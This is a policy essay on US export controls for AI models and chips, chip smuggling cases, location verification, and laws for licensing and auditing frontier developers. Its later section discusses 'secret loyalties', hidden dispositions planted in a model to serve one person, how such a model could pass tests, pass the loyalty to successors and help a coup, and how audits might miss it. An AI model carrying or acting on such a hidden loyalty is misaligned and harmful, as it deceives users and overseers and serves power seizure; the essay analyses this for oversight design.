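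The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would settle part of the dispute. It would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as it regulates their export, including through licences and penalties. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, and that senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill, S. 3519. The bill will lapse unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Even if it passes, BIS would have to decide which models to control, because the bill covers only access to items that are already controlled.

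For now, the bill weakens Commerce's position, because it suggests that the department needs Congress to grant it this power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had pushed for the bill. In November BIS acted without it, restricting remote access to computing power in foreign data centres. If the courts uphold that rule, Commerce will probably cite it in the next dispute over a model. But the chips in those data centres were exported, and BIS can attach conditions to their later use. Anthropic's weights never left the country, so the same reasoning doesn't automatically apply to them.

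### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls apply to open-weight models, because the export regulations don't cover most published technology and software. The Diffusion Rule kept this exclusion. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these models' risks, but only at the right points in the chain.

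The Diffusion Rule exempted published weights, so a company could have needed a licence to sell its weights to one hospital in India but not to publish them for anyone to download, including the Chinese army. A company that wanted to arm a foreign government with a model could therefore have posted the weights online and told that government where to find them.

Governments still have some control before a model is published. A developer exports unpublished weights when it shares them with a foreign partner or gives them to a foreign engineer in the United States. Governments can also withhold the chips needed for training. Congress or BIS could also require permission to publish weights. BIS already controls files that let a 3D printer or similar machine make a firearm, even after someone posts them online. A similar rule limited to models that pass a test of weapons-design ability, for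 example, would leave most open-weight developers alone.

Just Security published a good case against broader controls. An export control on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which defeats the purpose of releasing a model openly, and it would do little about domestic misuse. The article recommends deciding model by model whether to impose controls. That seems right, but someone would have to test each model before release and have the power to delay it, which amounts to a development licence.

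American publication rules also don't bind laboratories in China. The US government could act against the American companies that host Chinese models. An essay in Lawfare describes proposals to make these companies liable, as well as Bessent's threat of sanctions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Pressure on hosts would make Chinese models less convenient for American businesses, but it wouldn't stop a foreign state from running a copy on its own machines.

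### Whether weights are speech

Requiring a licence to publish weights might also violate the First Amendment, which makes it very hard for the US government to stop people from publishing. The usual precedent is from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required permission from the State Department, which refused it for both the source code and an academic paper describing the method. A district court held that both were speech and that the restriction was unconstitutional, as an essay in Lawfare recounts. The precedent is weaker than people sometimes claim, because an appeals court agreed with Bernstein in 1999 but then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the encryption rules before there was a final ruling.

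The court relied on the fact that people write and read source code, but nobody reads weights. A programmer can learn how encryption works from Bernstein's code, while a person looking at a model's billions of numbers would learn nothing without running it. On that view, weights are more like a machine part than written instructions. A different Lawfare essay argues that language models deserve the strongest protection because they are models of expression, though it accepts that this is contestable. If courts agreed, the government would have to show that each restriction was narrowly aimed at a compelling danger. A ban on sending weights to foreign military intelligence would probably pass that test, but a permanent version of the June order probably wouldn't.

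The courts may take years to decide whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) sensibly concludes that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court described suitable ones in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove that the film is unprotected. A law on weights could copy this by delaying a release for a short, fixed period while officials test the model and a judge reviews their evidence. The delay is essential because a malicious developer can upload the file in minutes, and it would be useless for the government to win the case after that.

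Presidents can't easily avoid the problem by using sanctions law instead. The main sanctions statute covers some cloud services, but Congress exempted "informational materials" from it. Legion argued in its complaint that a protection of this kind covers Fable's answers.

### Buying access through Singapore

Suppose a Chinese company on the Entity List wants to use an American model for hacking. Its subsidiary in Singapore, which has a different name and a local director, opens a business account and pays with a local bank card.

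The Entity List traditionally covers only the companies it names, so the subsidiary can buy controlled goods until BIS notices and lists it too. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own 50% or more. Two listed companies with 30% each would be enough, but a parent that is the only listed owner can avoid the rule by reducing its stake to 49%. BIS soon suspended the rule for a year. Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) says it is scheduled to return on 10 November 2026, and a seller should check whether BIS has extended the suspension.

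The bigger gap is that the Entity List restricts only exports. If hosted access isn't an export, even a listed parent company can buy it, and the provider's own terms are the only obstacle. Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms have excluded companies more than half owned by entities in China or other unsupported countries. This helps, but a company can drop such a policy whenever it comes under commercial pressure.

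The June letter would have stopped the Singapore subsidiary, because companies incorporated abroad are foreign persons. It would not have covered a Delaware subsidiary, except for any foreign staff. BIS's November rule on computing power has a better test, which depends on where a customer's ultimate parent is based and also covers access through an intermediary. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre won't supply that information, they have to resolve the matter before shipping. The rule is written for computing power in data centres abroad, so it doesn't seem to reach a model hosted in the United States. On WilmerHale's reading, it can still restrict some access to models, because it applies where an exporter knows that a permitted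 customer of a foreign data centre may be training models for a company in China or providing models to one. A law on hosted models could use the same ownership test but apply it only to customers who want dangerous abilities or very heavy use, so that students, for example, wouldn't have to document ownership.

If providers check who owns their customers, a state-backed buyer will use a reseller whose real owner doesn't appear on any register. The provider might still notice warning signs, such as a small Singapore consultancy that spends more on hacking queries than it earns. If a provider has never refused a customer because of its ownership, its checks probably aren't very careful.

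### Other governments

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation defines exports more broadly than the American rules do. Its definition includes making software or technology available electronically to someone outside the Union, and national authorities can require a licence for an unlisted item because of its likely military use. A company could still argue that a customer who only receives a model's answers hasn't received the software. During the Biden years, CEPA reported that the European Commission was finishing a risk assessment on whether to control AI exports.

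China has a list of technologies that companies can't export without permission. In 2020, while the US government was pressing for the sale of TikTok, the Chinese government added personalised recommendation technology to the list, which gave it a say over any deal. It has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to Chinese AI models too. That would be a sharp change for an industry that openly releases most of its best weights, and it would work only on models that hadn't been released yet.

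America's allies had the most to lose from the June order. The Diffusion Rule had favoured 18 countries, but under Lutnick's letter, Canada got no better treatment than China. A British bank that relies on an American model for its security now has to plan for losing it without warning or explanation. It could pay for a second supplier or run an open-weight model on its own machines, and many of the good open-weight models are Chinese. Another essay in Lawfare rejects the assumption that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals. The United States also gains little by frightening allies into buying elsewhere. The next emergency order could exempt existing customers in allied countries who have passed an identity check, but providers would have to start those checks before the emergency.

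## Export controls on chips and chip-making equipment

Nobody disputes that sending a chip to another country is an export, and customs officers can open a shipment and count the chips inside. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips, so smuggling one suitcase of them achieves little. Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. A government with influence over those three companies can affect most of the world's supply.

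### The rules in December 2026

The United States first restricted exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China on a large scale in October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and in December 2024 it extended them to more equipment and to the fast memory that AI chips need. The default was to refuse a licence for any of the best chips.

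In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US still keeps out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the H200 decision formal policy on 15 January. Officials now review applications to export the H200 and similar chips case by case.

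BIS decides which chips qualify for case-by-case review partly by their total processing performance (TPP). This is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, below the limit of 21,000. A separate limit covers how fast the chip can move data in and out of its memory.

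The seller must certify that American customers won't wait longer for their chips, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each batch. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. Because the testing has to happen in the United States, chips made in Taiwan must pass through American customs, where the government charges a 25% tariff.

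Companies applied to send China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). More than 30% of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). These approvals are hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping chips away from the Chinese military, although the Commerce Department says the January rule added significant security requirements.

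Few of these chips reached mainland China, largely because the Chinese government delayed them. Its state planning agency insisted on approving each purchase. By August 2026 the agency had let ByteDance and Tencent receive about 10,000 H200s each, while telling companies to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* calculates that Nvidia's reported stock of 500,000 H200s would need about 625 megawatts of power, more than all of Hong Kong's data centres have. Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

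Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. After BIS tightened the rules, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and many of their new data centres served customers in China. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access now limits these rentals. National Law Review explains that suppliers need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H200s. A data centre already over that limit has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also deleted the old control on model weights.

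BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, which surprised many of the companies involved. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting. If BIS punishes companies for what they did before November, those companies will have a reasonable complaint that they lacked fair notice.

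| Export | US rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blackwell or better chips to China | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal |
| H200 and similar chips to China | Licence needed; case by case, with the January conditions |
| Controlled chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal |
| Controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, case by case, unless the user is American-owned and the exporter files monthly reports |
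| Controlled chips for a data centre that rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese-owned company | Licence needed; case by case |

### How many chips a training run needs

Whether a smuggled shipment matters depends on what someone could train with it. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, close to the H200's speed, and does useful work 40% of the time because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, it performs about 3.5 × 10^19 useful operations a day. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in several laws, would then take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 100 days with about 29,000 chips.

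In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to The Cipher Brief, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. At an assumed price of $32,000 per chip, that is 5,000 chips, which would take about 580 days to complete the same run. The buyers probably received fewer chips and would need longer, because some of the chips never arrived and the black-market price may be higher than $32,000.

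Published estimates of all smuggling are much larger. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, based on sales contracts, company filings and people who knew about the deals. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on reported cases and other indirect evidence.

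| Supply of chips | Number of chips | Days for a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| Renting up to the new threshold | 750 | 3,900 |
| Hao Global, if every chip had arrived | 5,000 | 580 |
| H200s that ByteDance received by August 2026 | 10,000 | 290 |
| Financial Times estimate for three months of 2025 | 31,000 | 93 |
| Think tank's median estimate for 2024 | 140,000 | 21 |

National estimates of chip smuggling make it look more useful than it is, because the chips go to many buyers. A training run needs them in one place, or in a few places with very fast connections between them. Forty universities with 800 smuggled chips each couldn't easily combine them for one training run.

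Before November 2026, a Chinese company could have rented 29,000 chips in Malaysia and finished the run in 100 days without smuggling anything. It can't get around the new rule by renting 750 chips from each of forty data centres, because BIS adds together the chips in data centres that share work. It would have to hide either who owns it or the connection between the sites.

More efficient training changes the result just as much. If the computing needed for a given level of performance still halves every eight months, the owner of 5,000 chips could wait eight months and then match the original model in 290 days. That is about 530 days in total, which is faster than starting at once. DeepSeek said that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 116,000 chip-days. The Hao Global chips could have done that in just over three weeks. V3's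 training used well under 10^26 FLOP, but it was one of the best open-weight models of its time.

### Smuggling and enforcement

The smuggling in the Hao Global investigation took little technical skill. The smugglers bought chips through intermediaries, falsely said the customers were in the United States or in countries where no licence was required, and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN". PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation* reports that the paperwork allegedly described the goods as generic computer parts. More than $50 million came from China by wire transfer. Investigators have seized over $50 million in chips and cash from the wider network.

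Other cases vary widely in size. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 older Nvidia chips to China through a company posing as an estate agent. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men over the sale of about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in South-East Asia. The prosecutors alleged that many of the servers went on to China and that the conspirators used dummy servers to fool inspectors.

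Some allegations have not led to charges. According to The Cipher Brief, The Information reported that smugglers set up data centres in South-East Asia, waited for inspectors to approve them, then took them apart and carried the chips into China for DeepSeek. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centers".

The investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how slowly the government can act even when it has a suspect. Megaspeed began as part of a Chinese gaming company. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. At $32,000 a chip, that is at most 144,000 chips, since some of the money must have gone on other equipment. If a tenth of those chips had reached one laboratory in China, the laboratory could have completed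 the 10^26 FLOP run in about 200 days.

US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that they asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and that Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list in June. But BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies would divert chips. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but has not charged Megaspeed, which says it obeys the law.

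The listing came after weeks of scandal. US officials suspect Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with her. Before Megaspeed and the other six, BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). If BIS acts only after a scandal, it will miss smugglers who avoid publicity.

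BIS also has very few people to check where chips go. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australia. One person can't regularly visit every data centre in Malaysia, let alone open enough servers to notice that some are dummies.

Electricity bills could help officials check whether data centres are running the chips they claim to have. Tom's Hardware's figures imply that 10,000 H200s draw about 12.5 megawatts, before cooling. A data centre that claims to have that many chips but uses two megawatts has probably sold them or never switched them on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Comparing the two, if officials do it, would be far cheaper than posting an inspector to each site.

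### The three bills

On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee became the last congressional leader to agree to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Eastland reported this for Bloomberg and wrote that Congress still had to pass the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures will probably become law, but anyone applying them will need to check the final text.

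The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop the president from approving sales of the best chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reports that the original version required the government to notify Congress before letting adversaries buy any chip at least as good as the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that a House committee added a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China and approved the bill 42 to 2 in January.

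According to Eastland, the ban would last at least 18 months, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version of the bill with a permanent ban. According to both, the bill would also restrict remote access to the chips. BIS already restricts such access, but a later administration could repeal its rule much more easily than a statute.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It wouldn't ban any sales. The mechanism is meant to detect when a chip exported legally to Malaysia, for example, has been moved to China.

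Under the MATCH Act, American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from selling restricted chip-making machines to China. If that failed, the administration would have to impose the controls itself. US rules can cover a machine built in the Netherlands if its maker used American technology or parts, and BIS has used this power before. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators softened this so that they would only need American permission. This may be a significant concession, because the machines need constant maintenance, and a Chinese factory without spare parts or engineers would gradually produce fewer chips.

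### How a chip can prove where it is

A chip inside a data centre usually can't receive GPS signals, and its owner could fake them anyway. The most promising way to verify a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip. A trusted server at a known location sends a random number, and the chip signs it with the key and sends it back. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than two milliseconds, the chip is within about 200 kilometres of the server.

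Suppose the server is in Singapore and a customer says its chips are in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. A response within two milliseconds supports the customer's claim. Chips in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to respond, however good the connection.

The method proves only that a chip is near the server. A slow response might come from a chip in China or from one in a permitted data centre with a bad connection, so each region needs its own server. Even a fast response may not show which side of a border a chip is on. Hanoi, for example, is less than 200 kilometres from China.

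A smuggler could extract the key and put it in another machine near the server, and that machine would respond in place of the chip. This is difficult with a well-designed chip, but a state that has bought thousands of them can destroy a few while learning how. Disconnecting the chip is simpler. Officials would notice that it had stopped responding, but by then it might be in Shenzhen, and they couldn't get it back. They could block further sales to the customer, which would matter to a large data centre but not to a shell company that had already served its purpose.

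No location check detects renting. The chips really are in Malaysia, and the customer in Beijing uses them over the internet.

The industry has opposed making such mechanisms compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026) called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that they could reduce global trust in American chips. Customers have some reason to worry, because a mechanism that reports a chip's location to a foreign government could have flaws that let others interfere with the chip. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip.

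The claim that tracking is infeasible looks weaker since Nvidia announced, on 30 November 2026, that companies outside the US that rent out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track the chips' location for US government audits. This shows that tracking is feasible where a customer cooperates, but it is little evidence that tracking would work against a smuggler, who can alter or remove software much more easily than a key built into the chip.

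A sensible rule on location checks for chips would start with large foreign data centres, whose owners lose future supplies if a chip goes missing. Outside experts would be paid to try to defeat the checks before they became compulsory for every chip. If the checks show every chip in the right place while Chinese laboratories keep acquiring new chips, someone has probably defeated them.

### Whether the controls do more harm than good

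Nvidia once had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips, and Jensen Huang has estimated that the Chinese AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Losing that market has not obviously hurt Nvidia, whose revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October, 103% more than a year earlier. Only about 2% of that came from licensed sales to China. ASML has more to lose from the MATCH Act, since it expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China.

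The more serious worry is that Chinese customers who can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei. Huawei can use the income to improve its chips and eventually sell them to other countries. Nvidia's finance chief warned in February that Chinese chipmakers could "disrupt the structure of the global AI industry over the long term", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. A data centre in Brazil or Thailand that now needs an American licence also has a new reason to consider a Chinese supplier.

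This argument is weakened by Beijing's reluctance to buy American chips even when it could. It kept foreign chips out of state-funded data centres and delayed the H200s after Washington had approved them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already aimed at self-reliance. The controls have probably sped up a programme that China would have pursued anyway, though nobody can say by how much.

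The best evidence that the controls have slowed Chinese laboratories concerns DeepSeek. According to a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model and received 16,000. He reportedly said that Huawei could make about 750,000 chips in 2026 for all Chinese AI companies combined, and that he expected the shortage to last about three years. Even if Huawei's chips were as fast as Nvidia's H200s, a 10^26 FLOP training run would take 180 days on 16,000 of them, compared with two weeks on 200,000. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia's.

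A founder raising money has an obvious reason to blame delays on a shortage of chips. But the failed training runs also suggest a shortage, and smugglers' ability to find buyers suggests that Chinese companies still want chips they can't get legally. How far the controls have set China back is much harder to judge, because nobody knows what its laboratories would have built with unlimited chips. The controls may also have pushed them to find more efficient methods, which they will keep when the shortage ends.

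Even a successful chip control slows AI development across a whole country, not just in malevolent projects. A Chinese hospital that wants software to read X-rays needs the same chips as a military unit that wants to attack foreign hospitals. When chips are scarce, the government can decide who gets them, and the military unit will probably be among the first.

The unit may not need many chips, either. If it used 10^24 operations, 1% of the run above, to adapt an open-weight model for hacking, 300 chips could do the work in just over three months on the same assumptions. They would cost less than $10 million and fit into about forty servers. The unit could also rent them in Malaysia through a front company without reaching the 12 million TPP threshold, although other export rules forbid sales for military use if the seller knows about that use. An American company with the same plan wouldn't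 need to hide anything from BIS, because it can buy as many chips as it can afford and use them in the United States.

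## Licensing and auditing developers who may be lying

An American company that builds harmful AI at home doesn't need an export licence, and most of the rules that do apply rely on its own reports. A careless developer will usually report honestly, but these rules work against a malicious one only if someone can catch it lying.

A government can supervise developers at three levels. Under disclosure, the developer writes reports about its own models and the government reads them. Under independent audit, an outsider compares those reports with the developer's records, and sometimes with the model itself. Under a development licence, the developer can't train or release a model until a government agency agrees. A licence lets the agency stop a release, but the agency can't detect lies any better than its tests allow.

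### A model that secretly serves one person

A secret loyalty is a useful test of these rules. It is a hidden disposition, deliberately put into a model, to serve one person or group against the interests of its users or the public. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats secret loyalties as one of the main ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to take part. If AI systems do those people's jobs, a plotter who controls the systems needs far fewer human supporters. For example, the head of an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty and sell them to the army. Companies also use their existing models to help build the next ones, so a model with a secret loyalty might build the same loyalty into its successors.

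Nobody has publicly confirmed a secret loyalty in a commercial model. A model with one would probably behave well in ordinary tests and cause no reportable incidents until the people who planted it needed it. Those people might also sign the company's safety reports.

### What the rules require

Three American states now have laws regulating the largest AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, because developers sell the same models everywhere. The European Union imposes stricter duties, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

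| Rule | Who is covered | What they owe | Who checks | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | No routine check; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
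| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar, but the model must also have cost over $100 million in computing | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly audit | An outside auditor; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
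| EU AI Act, enforceable for these models since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation; for the largest models, also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | The European Commission, which can test the model itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor | The auditor | None |

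California relies on disclosure. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk, including summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. CalMatters notes that the public can't obtain these assessments under the state's records law. There are decent reasons for this secrecy, but it prevents outside researchers from comparing what a company told the state with what it told its customers. A developer that hides a model's secret loyalty from California will probably succeed until an employee talks or the model does something obvious. New York's law has a similar weakness, though its new office should at least have staff who can ask follow-up questions.

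Illinois goes further by requiring an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has good rules on independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything "reasonably necessary" for the job, but the developer may require the auditor to read the material on site and take no copies.

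However, the auditor's job is to check whether the developer complied with the act, which includes following its own safety framework. If the framework doesn't mention secret loyalties, an auditor could honestly report full compliance without looking for any. The state also receives only a version of the report that the developer has redacted. The developer has to justify the redactions, but a dishonest company can call an embarrassing paragraph a trade secret.

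The act's definitions also leave gaps in what a dishonest developer must report. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its "developer or user", so it could cover a secret loyalty that might lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But a developer must report deception as an incident only if the model deceives the developer. If a model deceives the company's customers on the chief executive's orders, the company could wait to report it until the model had caused serious harm. Developers must report stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured. Legislators could fix both problems by requiring developers to report any hidden disposition they find and any theft of weights.

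The ownership provision may be the most useful one against a developer that lies. From January 2027, a private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more, which could expose a foreign government behind a front company. The penalty for false information is only $1,000 a day. Illinois separately forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and these carry the higher penalties. It excuses statements a company made reasonably and in good faith.

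The EU rules are harder to evade. The Commission can demand documents, test a model through its public interface or its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can fine a developer for giving misleading information or refusing access, without having to prove that the model is dangerous. It can also order the developer to withdraw a model from the market. These powers would help against a secret loyalty only if officials used them without waiting for an incident. A developer can also avoid them by not offering the model in the EU.

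The White House accord has no penalty for concealment. NDTV Profit reported that President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that publicly claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it might be held liable for deceiving its customers, but only if someone discovered the lie.

Two California bills from 2025 addressed who should check AI developers. SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify developers who volunteered, and its original version gave certified developers some protection from lawsuits. If certifiers were easy to fool, that protection would give dishonest developers another reason to deceive them. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025, though the legislature may have acted on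 them in 2026.

### A bill that makes release conditional on access

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require AI developers to go through the federal government before offering their systems to customers. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025.

A developer would come under the bill as soon as it took steps to start a training run of more than 10^26 operations. It would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, if asked, hand over the model's code, weights and training data. Officials would run classified tests, including attacks by teams with the skills of sophisticated criminals or spies, and give the developer a formal report. Nobody could release such a model without taking part. The fine for breaking any of these rules would be at least $1 million a day.

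The bill doesn't require the model to pass, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that failed every test, unless another law prohibited it. Congress would learn about the result and could act. The department would have to recommend a permanent system, which might include licences, within 360 days of the bill becoming law. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

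The bill would also cover anyone who "substantially modifies" a model of this size, so a company that adapted an open-weight one for hacking would be covered even if someone else had trained it. It would not cover models below the threshold, many of which could be dangerous after adaptation. It also covers only models for use in "interstate or foreign commerce". A founder who built a model purely for his own political purposes might argue that this wasn't commerce, though American courts interpret the word broadly.

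The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would create a true development licence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need government authorisation to develop qualifying models and approval before releasing them. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, advanced development would pause until a new agency had written its rules. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve a company that did. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a forbidden system partly by its ability to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This is unusually close to the coup that Davidson and his co-authors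 describe, but the definition depends on capability, so it wouldn't cover a less capable model with a secret loyalty that could still help a plotter.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring every AI company to hold a bank-style federal charter. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* reports that officials would test models in government facilities and approve each release. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the plan and notes that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already must accept public terms before doing business. Jayapal's framework would also split AI from Big Tech platforms and put union and public-interest seats on boards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Outside directors might take an employee's suspicions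 about the chief executive more seriously than his own allies would, but someone would still have to report those suspicions to them.

### For and against a licence

The argument for checking models before release is that nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. MIRI, a research institute that warns AI could cause human extinction, adds in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) that the bill would give the government the awareness it needs to keep up with a fast-changing technology. That would be valuable even if officials never blocked a release, because they now often learn about a model's abilities from the company that sells it.

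Opponents worry about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it supervises. Very few people understand these models, and most who do work for the companies or might want to. Some companies also want to write the rules. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic gave members of Congress that year. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. A secret loyalty probably wouldn't qualify, since the model would be under its developer's control. I doubt that Anthropic left out secret loyalties to protect itself, but companies naturally write rules about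 the dangers they expect from their models rather than from their executives.

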